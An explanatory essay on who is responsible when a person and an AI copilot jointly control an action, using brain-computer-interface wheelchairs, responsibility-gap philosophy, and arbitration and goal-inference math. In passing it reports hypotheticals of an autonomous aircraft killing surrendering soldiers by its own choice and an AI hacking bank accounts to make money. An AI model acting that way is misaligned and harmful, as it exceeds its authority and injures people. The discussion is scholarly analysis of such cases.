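# Responsibility for actions that a person and a machine produce together

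## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share control of one action?

In shared control, a person's input and a machine's own control together determine one output. In some experimental wheelchairs, for example, the user pushes a joystick, a computer plans a path using sensor data, and the wheels follow a mixture of the two. If the chair hits somebody, it can be hard to say whose action the collision was, and therefore who should be held responsible for it.

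Brain-computer interfaces with AI assistance are the clearest case, because the person helps control the action without any muscle movement that others could see. Neuroethicists, who study the ethics of brain science and technology, have debated since about 2009 who is responsible for what these devices do. The question also arises outside medicine, because AI assistants act on instructions that their users left incomplete.

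### From brain signal to movement

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, break the process into four elements: the user generates brain signals, an instrument measures them, an algorithm decodes them, and a command goes out to a device such as a wheelchair. AI assistance adds a component, the copilot, between the decoding and the command.

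Users of many BCIs produce the signal on purpose, often by imagining a movement. The mental act does not have to resemble its result. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems*, a review of brain-controlled robots, describes a wheelchair whose users imagined moving the left hand to turn left, rested to go forward, and did a word-association task to turn right. Other BCIs flash lights or play sounds and detect the brain's reaction, and some monitor the brain and act when a predefined state occurs. Electroencephalography (EEG) records signals from the scalp without surgery. Electrodes on or in the brain give a cleaner signal but carry the risks of surgery, as Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017) explain in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*.

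The decoder is the algorithm that estimates from these signals what the user is trying to do. Its output is a guess, and often a poor one when the signals come from scalp electrodes. In *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*, Vanacker, Millán and colleagues (2007) had two able-bodied beginners steer a simulated wheelchair by EEG. Twice a second, the decoder assigned a probability to each of three commands: forward, left and right. On the first day, it ranked the intended direction highest 57 percent of the time for one volunteer and 47 percent for the other. Both later reached 63 or 64 percent, though one then slipped back. Noise is still a problem for scalp recordings. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had their system act only after the decoder gave the same answer three times in a row.

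The copilot is the AI component that infers the user's goal and adds its own control to help reach it. It can use information that the brain signal lacks, such as a camera image or a laser scan of the room. Vanacker and colleagues built a simple copilot for a wheelchair. A scanner searched for gaps wide enough for the wheelchair, and the software treated each gap as a possible destination and gave less weight to commands that pointed at a wall. This helped a lot when the brain signal was poor, but it could make the result worse when a volunteer was steering very well. The designers also built the software to assume that the user wanted to travel smoothly forward, without stopping or backing up, so they had decided part of the user's intention in advance.

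Newer copilots do more. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes how engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles paired an EEG decoder with a camera-based AI that helped users move a cursor or a robotic arm. All four participants finished their tasks faster with the copilot. One of them, a man paralysed from the waist down, moved four blocks with the arm in about six and a half minutes but could not complete the task without the copilot. Four people are too few to say how well such a system would work in general. But his result matters for the ethics because it means that some users can perform an action only by sharing control of it.

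### Devices that act on the brain

Other devices send signals into the brain. Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and other conditions, delivers electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. A conventional device keeps to settings that a clinician has chosen. A closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts its output in response, without a person setting each step. Medtronic (2025), which makes one such system, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. The company also reports that Canada licensed it in 2026.

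Medtronic calls this product a BCI, but Burwell and colleagues reserve the term for devices that detect signals conveying an intention and translate them into output. They note that researchers have never agreed on a definition. The narrower usage is more helpful here because it distinguishes a person steering a wheelchair, who is telling the device what to do, from a person with an adaptive stimulator, who is not. Stimulation also raises a separate worry, because it can sometimes alter a patient's mood or motives. One device can combine both types, however. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander reported on a stroke patient whose CorTec implant both delivered therapeutic stimulation and let the patient control a computer.

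### What people use in 2026

In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved the sale of NEO, a brain implant made by Neuracle. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) describes it as the first implantable brain-computer interface in its regulatory class to reach the market anywhere, after a trial with 32 cases. The implant is about the size of a coin, sits on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*. The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device* reports that patients must be 18 to 60, have a particular kind of spinal cord injury, and be unable to grasp but still have some movement in the upper arm.

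Comparable implants in the United States are still in trials. In November 2026, the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin what the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the country, a late-stage study that could support an application for approval. Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by then, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Paradromics, whose implant turns intended speech into text or sound, is at an earlier stage and opened its feasibility study to patients across the country in October. Tu (2026) found in a safety review that implanted BCIs are beginning to move out of the laboratory into long-term and home use, but the studies are small, some count the same patients twice, and long-term follow-up is incomplete.

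Stimulators are far more common than wheelchairs that people steer by brain signals. More than 40,000 people had Medtronic's Percept stimulator by early 2025, by the company's count in Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic’s adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson’s disease*. That figure includes people who don't use the adaptive mode. The wheelchairs are still a research project. One 2025 study, *Feasibility of Embodied Dynamics Based Bayesian Learning for Continuous Pursuit Motion Control*, analysed four users following a target.

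### Between using a tool and giving an order

A person and a machine share control of an action when both contribute to the same movement while it is happening. With a tool, such as a hammer or an ordinary powered wheelchair that goes where the joystick points, the person controls the whole movement. In delegation, the person gives an order and the machine then acts alone, as when a passenger tells a self-driving taxi where to go.

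In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a wheelchair with three control modes. They had 21 unimpaired people ride it down a narrow corridor full of whiteboards and inflatable dummies. In manual mode, the riders steered with a game controller. In autonomous mode, they picked a destination and sat still. In shared mode, they picked a destination and could push the joystick whenever they liked, and the chair planned its route from both their input and its map. The measured rate of joystick input fell from 61 percent in manual mode to 14 percent in shared mode. Over two runs per person, the chair had 27 collisions in manual mode, 158 in autonomous mode and 18 in shared mode.

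The last figure is only weak evidence for sharing, because everybody drove in shared mode last, after four practice runs' worth of experience with the same corridor, and the difference between 18 and 27 was not statistically significant. The trial does support the claim that people made up for many of a bad autonomous planner's mistakes. In shared mode, the driver's and the software's contributions could also mix so thoroughly that someone watching the chair clip a whiteboard could not have told from the movement alone which of them had caused it.

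BCIs cover the same range. The wheelchair with the word-association command was close to a tool. Another in the same review let the user choose a destination from a list with a slow BCI and stop the chair with a faster one, so the user delegated the driving but could interrupt it. The terminology is inconsistent. In the "shared autonomy" that Douglas and colleagues tested in a simulated kitchen, users chose an object, an action and a landmark, and the robot then drove to the landmark by itself. This divides the job into parts and assigns each part to either the user or the robot. When control is shared in the stricter sense, a single turn of the wheels can be partly the user's and partly the copilot's, and a number called the arbitration weight sets how much of the output comes from the machine's command.

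The difference matters for responsibility because a delegated task leaves an order that an investigator can compare with the result. If the taxi drives to the wrong address, the request shows whether the passenger mistyped it. Under shared control with a BCI, there may be no separate order to check, only a stream of brain signals and the decoder's uncertain reading of them.

### What "responsible" can mean

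If several diners fall ill after eating oysters at a restaurant, the cook who served the oysters is causally responsible, because serving them helped make the diners ill. The refrigerator is also causally responsible if it broke down overnight. Calling something causally responsible does not criticize it, and machines can be causally responsible just as people can.

The cook is blameworthy only if they did something wrong, such as ignoring a bad smell. The head chef is answerable to the diners, who can rightly demand an explanation even if everybody in the kitchen took proper care. The duties of a role exist before anything goes wrong. Somebody had the job of checking the delivery that morning, and it would have been their job even if nobody had fallen ill.

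Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear punishment. It often depends on fault, but strict liability requires no proof of fault, and many legal systems make producers of contaminated food pay for harm on that basis. So a company may have to pay for an accident even if nobody there did wrong, and clearing everyone of blame does not settle who should pay.

Philosophers commonly attach two conditions to blame. One, the control condition, requires that the person could have steered or prevented what happened. If a car's brakes fail without warning a week after a mechanic passed them, the driver does not deserve blame for hitting the car in front. If the driver had ignored a warning light for a month, they would deserve blame, because they could have prevented the crash by going to a garage, even though they could not stop in time once the brakes failed.

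The knowledge condition requires that a responsible person knew, or should have known, what could happen. A host who serves almond cake to a guest with a nut allergy is not to blame for the reaction if the guest never mentioned the allergy. But if the guest mentioned it in a written reply to the invitation, and the host didn't bother to read to the end, the host's ignorance is no excuse.

Shared control makes both conditions harder to apply. A BCI user has some control over the device, but only through a noisy channel. Wolkenstein and colleagues point out that the resulting movement may surprise the user because the algorithm that helped to form it is opaque. The engineers who built the copilot understand it far better, but they are not present when it acts.

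### Ana's wheelchair

An invented case combines these difficulties. Ana, who is paralysed, steers a wheelchair through a brain-computer interface. She means to go straight on, but the copilot infers that she is heading for a door on the right and adds a turn, and the chair hits a bystander.

The copilot's error is an ordinary one. The software that Vanacker and colleagues used in 2007 was designed to detect openings such as doors, and a system built on the assumption that people head for openings will sometimes be wrong about a person who is passing one. The error would have mattered little if the chair had only taken Ana a metre out of her way. Wolkenstein and colleagues observe that in most BCI use, the person who uses the algorithm also bears the consequences of its mistakes. They add that this changes when a wheelchair hits a bystander, who never agreed to take that risk.

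Ana set the chair in motion but did not want it to turn. The turn came from the copilot, which cannot pay damages or feel ashamed. Its designers decided how it would guess a user's goal, but they did not know that Ana would be in this corridor or that anyone would be standing by the door. Who, if anyone, is responsible for the collision, and in what sense?

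## What is a responsibility gap, and is there really one?

Perhaps nobody is responsible for Ana's collision. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. When lightning kills a hiker, there is no gap, because nobody ought to be responsible. Ana's collision seems different, because she was driving the wheelchair and other people had decided how it would steer.

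### The argument from learning machines

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The maker hands control to the operator by describing in a manual what the machine will do in normal use. Candles come with an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

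A machine that keeps learning after it is sold has no such manual. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that takes commands from Earth but also steers around obstacles by itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and uses this information to choose its path. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover picked up the misleading experience on Mars.

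Another example is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait isn't a defect either, because the system has to make errors in order to learn.

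The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge of the relevant facts.
2. For some of what a learning machine does, neither its maker nor its operator had enough of either.
3. The machine cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to deal with the gap in both morality and law. Nearly all of the paper supports the second premise, and he gives almost no separate argument for the third.

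*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so whom should a court try when an AI does it?

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. A system that learns will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for the shells that land off target.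 Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because a court would then be punishing the officer for decisions the officer did not control.

The last candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if we punished it and then found it innocent. Replacing soldiers with such machines would defeat the purpose, because the machines' deaths would matter as much as soldiers' deaths. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to resemble child soldiers for the foreseeable future, too independent for their commanders to control but not developed enough to deserve punishment.

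He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem.

This argument depends heavily on its scenario, in which the aircraft acts for reasons of its own. Ana's copilot only made a bad guess about a door. Sparrow himself treats a weapon that merely goes astray like artillery, where the person who fires it stays responsible. A wheelchair that misreads its user is much closer to a stray shell than to a robot that has decided to kill prisoners.

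### What exactly is missing

After an accident, a victim may want money, an explanation or somebody's punishment, and may get one without the others. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argued that compensation is easier to arrange than retribution. Strict liability or an insurance fund can cover victims' losses, but people who have suffered a harm also look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. If robots cause more of the harm, and neither the robots nor their makers usually deserve punishment, this desire will have no proper target.

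Danaher cites experiments by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley as evidence that people think this way. Their participants tended to punish in proportion to the wrong and to the wrongdoer's blameworthiness, even when they claimed to care more about deterrence. Danaher also points to the 2008 financial crisis, after which fines for banks did not satisfy a public that wanted bankers punished.

This gap is odd, as Danaher admits, because someone who believes in retribution has no complaint if nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. The danger is that people who want a culprit will blame someone who doesn't deserve it. In Ana's corridor that would probably be Ana, because she is the only candidate the witnesses can see.

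Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem differently.

| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people around them | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis |
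| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A state whose private contractors cannot or will not explain mistakes in its welfare software |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A manager who sincerely believes that a product's effect on privacy is somebody else's concern |

Moral accountability in this sense is close to what the previous section called answerability. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap can leave another open. Software that explained its diagnoses would help the doctor but would not change the manager's mind.

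Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem. Companies and government departments have long caused harm to which so many people contributed that no individual clearly deserves the blame. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, derive a gap from a formal definition and an example of three dancers who fail to coordinate their costumes. On this view, AI makes an old problem worse by adding more contributors and making their joint behaviour harder to predict. This claim is more modest than Matthias's and easier to defend.

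### How much control does blame require?

The first premise doesn't specify how much control and knowledge responsibility requires. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that people also lack full control over their own acts and full insight into them. Someone who snaps at a colleague often can't say why, and may not have expected to do it. If blame required complete control and insight, hardly anyone would ever deserve it. So anyone who thinks that people are sometimes to blame has to accept a looser standard, which the makers and users of AI might also meet.

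This argument works against a demanding version of the premise, but less well against the version Matthias stated, which asks for control "in a suitable sense", a phrase borrowed from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. A copilot also differs from a bad temper. The process that made the person snap may be opaque, but nobody doubts that the temper was their own, whereas the process that turned Ana's wheelchair was designed by one group of people and was running in somebody else's chair. Vallor and Vierkant give good grounds for thinking that opacity alone does not excuse anyone, but we would still have to work out which person the opaque process belongs to.

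Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. He opposes both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, and regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of technology. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, points out that if a gap were only a shortcoming in how we currently assign blame, we could close it by assigning blame differently. Practices do change, but most writers on the subject worry that the people blamed under a new practice would not deserve it.

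### Blame for switching the machine on

Königs disputes the second premise with an example. An engineer designs, programs and operates an autonomous vehicle alone. Once it sets off, she can't control it or predict precisely what it will do. She has made no effort to find out what might go wrong, and it injures some bystanders. She is clearly to blame because, although she couldn't control the vehicle once it set off, she could have tested it first or kept it off the road.

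Königs credits Himmelreich (2019), Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2018), and others with the same observation, and lists them among the writers who deny that gaps arise. Königs himself makes the weaker claim that there can be no gap where somebody was careless or malicious, and therefore that a gap could arise only where everyone took proper care.

Matthias addresses this reply in footnotes. In one, he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate point. In another, he argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help us decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run within one percent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors.

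This looks like the weakest step in the argument. Blame doesn't usually require knowledge of the particular harm. A landlord who leaves a staircase unlit doesn't know who will fall or when, but is still to blame when somebody does. A company that knows its elevator will sometimes strand people meets the knowledge condition, and it can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

If a company tested an ordinary machine fully and warned everyone about its risks, but the machine still did damage through bad luck, we would call the damage an accident and blame nobody. Königs therefore asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to name conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage, but deserves none because the machine was autonomous. He argues that nobody has yet done so.

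Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a partial answer, although they were replying to other critics, Simpson and Müller, who had compared AI to bridges that collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. Engineers know what precautions are reasonable for bridges, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is in dispute for AI. So there may be harms for which nobody can fairly say whether the designers did enough. But this is a gap in the standards, and it seems that testing and experience could in principle narrow it.

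Himmelreich's definition, as Königs quotes it, is meant to separate a gap from a mere accident. There is a gap when a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human would have been responsible if they had done it. That fits the case of the surrendering soldiers well. Königs objects that the answer depends on how one fills in the details of the human version, and Ana's case supports this. If an attendant had pushed her chair into the bystander, we would want to know whether the attendant had looked first.

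Danaher considers a broader version of the reply, on which it is always reckless or grossly negligent to build a highly autonomous machine that could do serious harm. He rejects it because we don't treat the makers of other useful devices this way when people misuse them, and because it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected.

Danaher also argues that even where someone is to blame, the blame may be too small for the harm, which he calls the attenuation problem. Suppose a programmer skipped an afternoon of testing and somebody died. The programmer deserves blame for skipping the testing, but that is much less than people want to assign for a death. On a large team, each member would bear only part of even that blame. The problem is larger on Danaher's view because he thinks retribution requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which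 excludes ordinary carelessness.

Danaher and Königs disagree less than it seems. Königs counts a case as a gap only if the machine's autonomy cancels responsibility entirely, whereas Danaher also counts a shortfall in responsibility. Both could agree that the programmer deserves a little blame.

The shortfall between small faults and large harms is real, but machines did not introduce it. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds may kill a child or get home without incident, and the glance is the same either way. Most people accept this mismatch, though not comfortably. A lapse in design is arguably worse than a lapse at the wheel, because the designers know that every copy they sell will repeat it. Skipping an afternoon of testing is a more serious fault when a copilot's bias toward doors will be built into thousands of wheelchairs.

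### If not the people, then the machine?

People do blame machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a study in which participants blamed an AI that hacked bank accounts more than the user who had only told it to make money. But the fact that people blame a machine doesn't show that it deserves blame. Danaher doubts that robots have the beliefs and intentions that culpability requires, or would be sensitive to moral reasons even if they did. He also warns that if blaming the robot satisfied everybody, manufacturers would have an incentive to build robots that attract blame, so as to avoid it themselves.

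Some researchers hope to program moral competence into robots, which Wolkenstein and colleagues list among the proposed ways to close the gap. This would not help Ana's bystander, because software that guesses whether somebody is heading for a door is far from being able to understand an accusation. The third premise therefore still holds for machines like that.

The conclusion that nobody is responsible is less certain. Kiener (2025) argues that there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, with many agents responsible for the harm that AI causes. How far this contradicts the gap argument depends on the sense of "responsible". Ana, the designers and the company that sold the chair might all owe the bystander an explanation, even if none of them deserves much blame. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, makes the related argument that computing professionals must take responsibility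 for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether certain people could take on responsibility just by declaring that they do.

A gap in blame does not imply a gap in answerability. This is easy to miss in the original argument, because its first premise covers several kinds of responsibility at once. Blame depends heavily on control over the particular outcome, but answerability, which means having to explain what happened, depends on it much less. For example, a company can explain a failure that it could not have prevented.

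### Would a gap be a bad thing?

The usual worry is about incentives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can legitimately avoid blame will put less effort into safety, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation. Königs replies that careless people remain blameworthy, so a gap that opens only where everybody has been careful does not weaken the incentive to take care.

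That reply works as long as outsiders can tell who was careful. If a system is so complicated that negligent designers can pass for unlucky ones, they escape blame they deserve. Somebody is responsible in such a case and we just can't prove it, so strictly speaking this isn't a responsibility gap. But the victim may be no better off than if nobody were responsible.

Königs is also unconvinced that killing people with autonomous weapons disrespects them. He suggests that people can show respect in other ways, such as with a monument or a minute's silence, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. The last point is strong, but the monument is a less convincing example. Sparrow thought that grieving relatives were entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were, and they can't learn this from a monument.

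Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects that a gap nobody needs to worry about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. But this is largely a dispute about a word. Königs's definition of a gap does not say that somebody *ought* to be responsible, and he had already granted that if it did, his claim would become that such gaps do not exist. Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), concludes that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The proposal has some appeal, given how much of the debate depends on rival definitions.

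Danaher has come to think that some gaps are good. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) starts from choices in which every option wrongs somebody, such as a doctor's choice of which of two patients gets the only ventilator. The doctor can pretend that the choice is not tragic, make it and live with it, or hand it to somebody else, who then has to live with it. A machine could make the choice without suffering for it. Insisting on finding a person to blame afterwards would remove that advantage, so Danaher argues that we should accept the gap in such cases.

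The argument depends on the choice being tragic. In the case of Ana's copilot, going straight on would have been better for everybody, so the machine didn't spare anyone a tragic choice.

### When the person is still there

Early in his story about the rover, Matthias concludes that the operator is not responsible. The rover is under shared control, since it takes commands from Earth and also steers itself, but Matthias treats the two contributions as separable. He reasons that the rover ended up in the hole because of a decision by the software, not a command from Earth.

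A brain-computer interface (BCI) makes it harder to separate the person's contribution from the machine's, and Wolkenstein and colleagues trace the possible responsibility gap in BCIs to this difficulty. Ana was sending signals the whole time her chair was moving down the corridor. She meant to move, and the chair was moving partly because of her.

Sparrow briefly considers a similar case, in which a fighter pilot relies on an AI to interpret the radar and mark each object on a screen as friend or foe. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the AI mislabels an object and the pilot shoots it. He leaves the question open, but raising it shows that he does not think a human decision at the end would remove the problem. The pilot still chose to fire before doing so, whereas Ana never chose the turn. The copilot added it to a movement she had already begun, rather than advising her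 to make it.

Ana's case doesn't require a machine that learns, either. The designers of the 2007 wheelchair software themselves built in its preference for openings, so they could have foreseen an error like the one in her corridor. That makes it harder for them to plead ignorance than it was for the elevator company. Ana had some control over the chair, and if it had pulled towards doors before, she also had some warning. It would be wrong to treat her either as a passenger or as if she had steered into the bystander. The dispute is over how much responsibility she bears for the collision, which depends on what the copilot added to her command and whether she had time to stop it.

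## How do machines blend a person's intent with their own control?

The copilot that turned Ana's wheelchair had to predict where she was going and combine her command with one of its own. Engineers can do each in several ways, and the differences affect who could have prevented the collision.

### Guessing the goal

A copilot typically keeps a list of places or objects that the user might want, with a probability for each. When a new input arrives, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

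P(goal | input) ∝ P(input | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the input came in. P(input | goal) is how likely a person would be to produce that input if they wanted that goal. The software multiplies the two for every goal on the list, then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose Ana's copilot considers two possible goals, the far end of the corridor and the door on the right. Most people who come this way use the door, so the designers gave it a prior of 0.8 and the far end 0.2. The decoder now outputs "forward". Somebody heading for the far end would produce that reading 60 percent of the time. Somebody heading for the door would produce it only 30 percent of the time, because door users have often started turning by this point. Multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.12 for the far end and 0.24 for the door, so the door has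 a probability of two-thirds. Ana's signal was evidence for the far end, but it was too weak to outweigh the prior.

If the decoder keeps outputting "forward", each reading halves the odds of the door relative to the far end, and after three readings the far end is twice as likely as the door. At two readings a second, the rate of the 2007 wheelchair software, that takes a second and a half, during which the chair keeps moving.

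The other term, P(input | goal), requires a model of how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, take theirs from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Such models usually assume that people head for their goals fairly efficiently, with some noise, so a person who takes a detour for their own reasons will appear to be heading somewhere else.

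The list of goals can also be wrong. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that earlier methods assumed the software knew all the candidate goals, how the user steered and the physics of the device, and proposes a method that relaxes those assumptions. If Ana had wanted to stop and talk to the bystander, a copilot with only two goals on its list would still have divided all of the probability between the far end and the door.

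### Averaging two commands

Once it has a guess, the copilot works out its own command and mixes it with the user's. Dragan and Srinivasa call this policy blending, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form it is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_user + α·u_machine

Here u is the command sent to the motors and α is the arbitration weight, which ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for teaching robots by correcting them, uses the same formula.

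The weight α is hard to choose. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) warns that the formula is less simple than it looks, because the right weight depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the robot's own plan is. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that the weight should vary with the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and with who the user is. This is sensible engineering, but a person with a noisy brain signal may then have less control over the movement than a person with a clear one.

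For Ana's corridor, we can write each command as a pair of numbers, the first for movement to the right and the second for movement forward. Ana's command is (0, 1), straight ahead. The copilot's is (0.8, 0.6), which points about 53 degrees to the right, through the door. The bystander is standing between 25 and 40 degrees to the right. At α = 0.6, the output is

0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.48, 0.76)

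which points about 32 degrees to the right and hits the bystander. Other weights give other results.

| α | Output (right, forward) | Direction | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Ana alone) | (0, 1) | 0° | missed |
| 0.3 | (0.24, 0.88) | 15° | missed |
| 0.6 | (0.48, 0.76) | 32° | hit |
| 1 (copilot alone) | (0.8, 0.6) | 53° | missed |

Both commands were safe. Ana would have passed the bystander on one side and the copilot on the other, but the average of the two headed toward the bystander. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) notes that blending a safe command from the operator with a safe one from the machine can produce an unsafe path.

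Removing either Ana's input or the copilot's would have prevented the collision, so α = 0.6 doesn't mean that the copilot was 60 percent responsible. Giving the copilot enough extra control would also have prevented it, since the chair hits the bystander only when α is between about 0.47 and 0.74. If Ana and the copilot had both steered straight at the bystander, α would have made no difference to the chair's path. A measure of responsibility would have to account for what each party could have changed, which α doesn't capture.

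Somebody also chose the value 0.6, or the rule that produced it. That choice was a third contribution to the collision, and unlike the copilot's command, it came from people who could have tested it beforehand.

### Planning for several goals at once

A blending system of the usual kind settles on the likeliest goal and then helps the user towards it. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed keeping all the goals in play. Their system looks for the action with the lowest expected cost:

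expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal | input) × cost(action, goal)

The cost might be the time it would take to reach the goal after starting with that action. Finding the best action is intractable because the machine would have to account for everything it might learn from the user's future inputs. Hindsight optimisation simplifies the problem by assuming that the real goal will become known immediately after the machine's next move, so the machine can calculate the cost for each goal separately and average the results. This method therefore ignores the benefit of actions that would help reveal the goal, such as slowing down to wait for another reading.

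With a probability of one-third for the far end and two-thirds for the door, and some invented travel times, Ana's options look like this:

| Direction | Seconds if she wants the far end | Seconds if she wants the door | Expected seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9 | 18 | 15 |
| 32° | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 53° | 21 | 9 | 13 |

In an empty corridor, the method picks 32 degrees, the same compromise that blending produced. But the designers can add a very large penalty for hitting somebody, which rules out 32 degrees when a bystander is in the way. The chair then goes 53 degrees to the right, which keeps the bystander safe but still doesn't take Ana where she wanted to go.

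Here the software protects the bystander by checking the movement the chair will actually make. In the blending version, the copilot planned a safe path and then averaged it with something else. A careful designer could also check the average before sending it to the wheels, so blending doesn't make the collision unavoidable. This counts against the makers of Ana's chair if they left out the check.

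*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) describes a broader choice between combining human and machine commands in parallel, as blending does, and arranging them in series. In a series system, the machine weighs the user's command as evidence, along with its other information, and then issues the only command that reaches the robot. This requires no blending weight α that someone could mistake for a share of responsibility, but the user no longer commands the robot directly.

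People finished tasks faster and with less input using Javdani and colleagues' method than with ordinary predict-then-blend assistance, but their ratings were mixed because some minded losing control.

Under either method, users may not know which goal the machine has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a person reaching for a tissue near a cup. Even if the robot assigns a high probability to the tissue, the fastest path towards it also leads towards the cup, so the person can't tell whether to keep steering or let go of the joystick. The paper proposes having the robot move in a way that makes the inferred goal obvious. An early, exaggerated swing towards the door would have given Ana more warning, though in a crowded corridor it would need its own safety check.

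### What the UCLA copilots could see

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), by Johannes Lee and colleagues, reports the experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which a paralysed man moved four blocks with a copilot's help. The experiment was simpler in some ways than the mathematics above.

Their decoder used a neural network to pick out patterns in the EEG and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements, to turn them into smooth movement. The paralysed participant produced the signals by trying to move his legs. The team wanted to be sure that the decoder wasn't just picking up eye movements towards the target. During calibration, they therefore showed each instruction, such as "left leg", at a place on the screen unrelated to its meaning, so that where somebody looked gave no clue to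 which leg they were trying to move.

The first of the two copilots helped participants control a cursor. The researchers trained it for 1.2 million steps by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Participants had to reach targets arranged in a circle and stay on each for half a second. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the copilot raised the rate at which they hit targets 2.1-fold for the three participants without paralysis and 3.9-fold for the paralysed man. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, gave the largest gain as 4.3-fold.

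The second copilot operated the robotic arm. It used a camera view of the table and an off-the-shelf detector to locate every "small cube" and every "cross", which marked a place where a block could go. It was not given the sequence that the participant was supposed to follow. The participant steered the hand, and whenever the hand came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or cross, the arm automatically picked up or put down a block.

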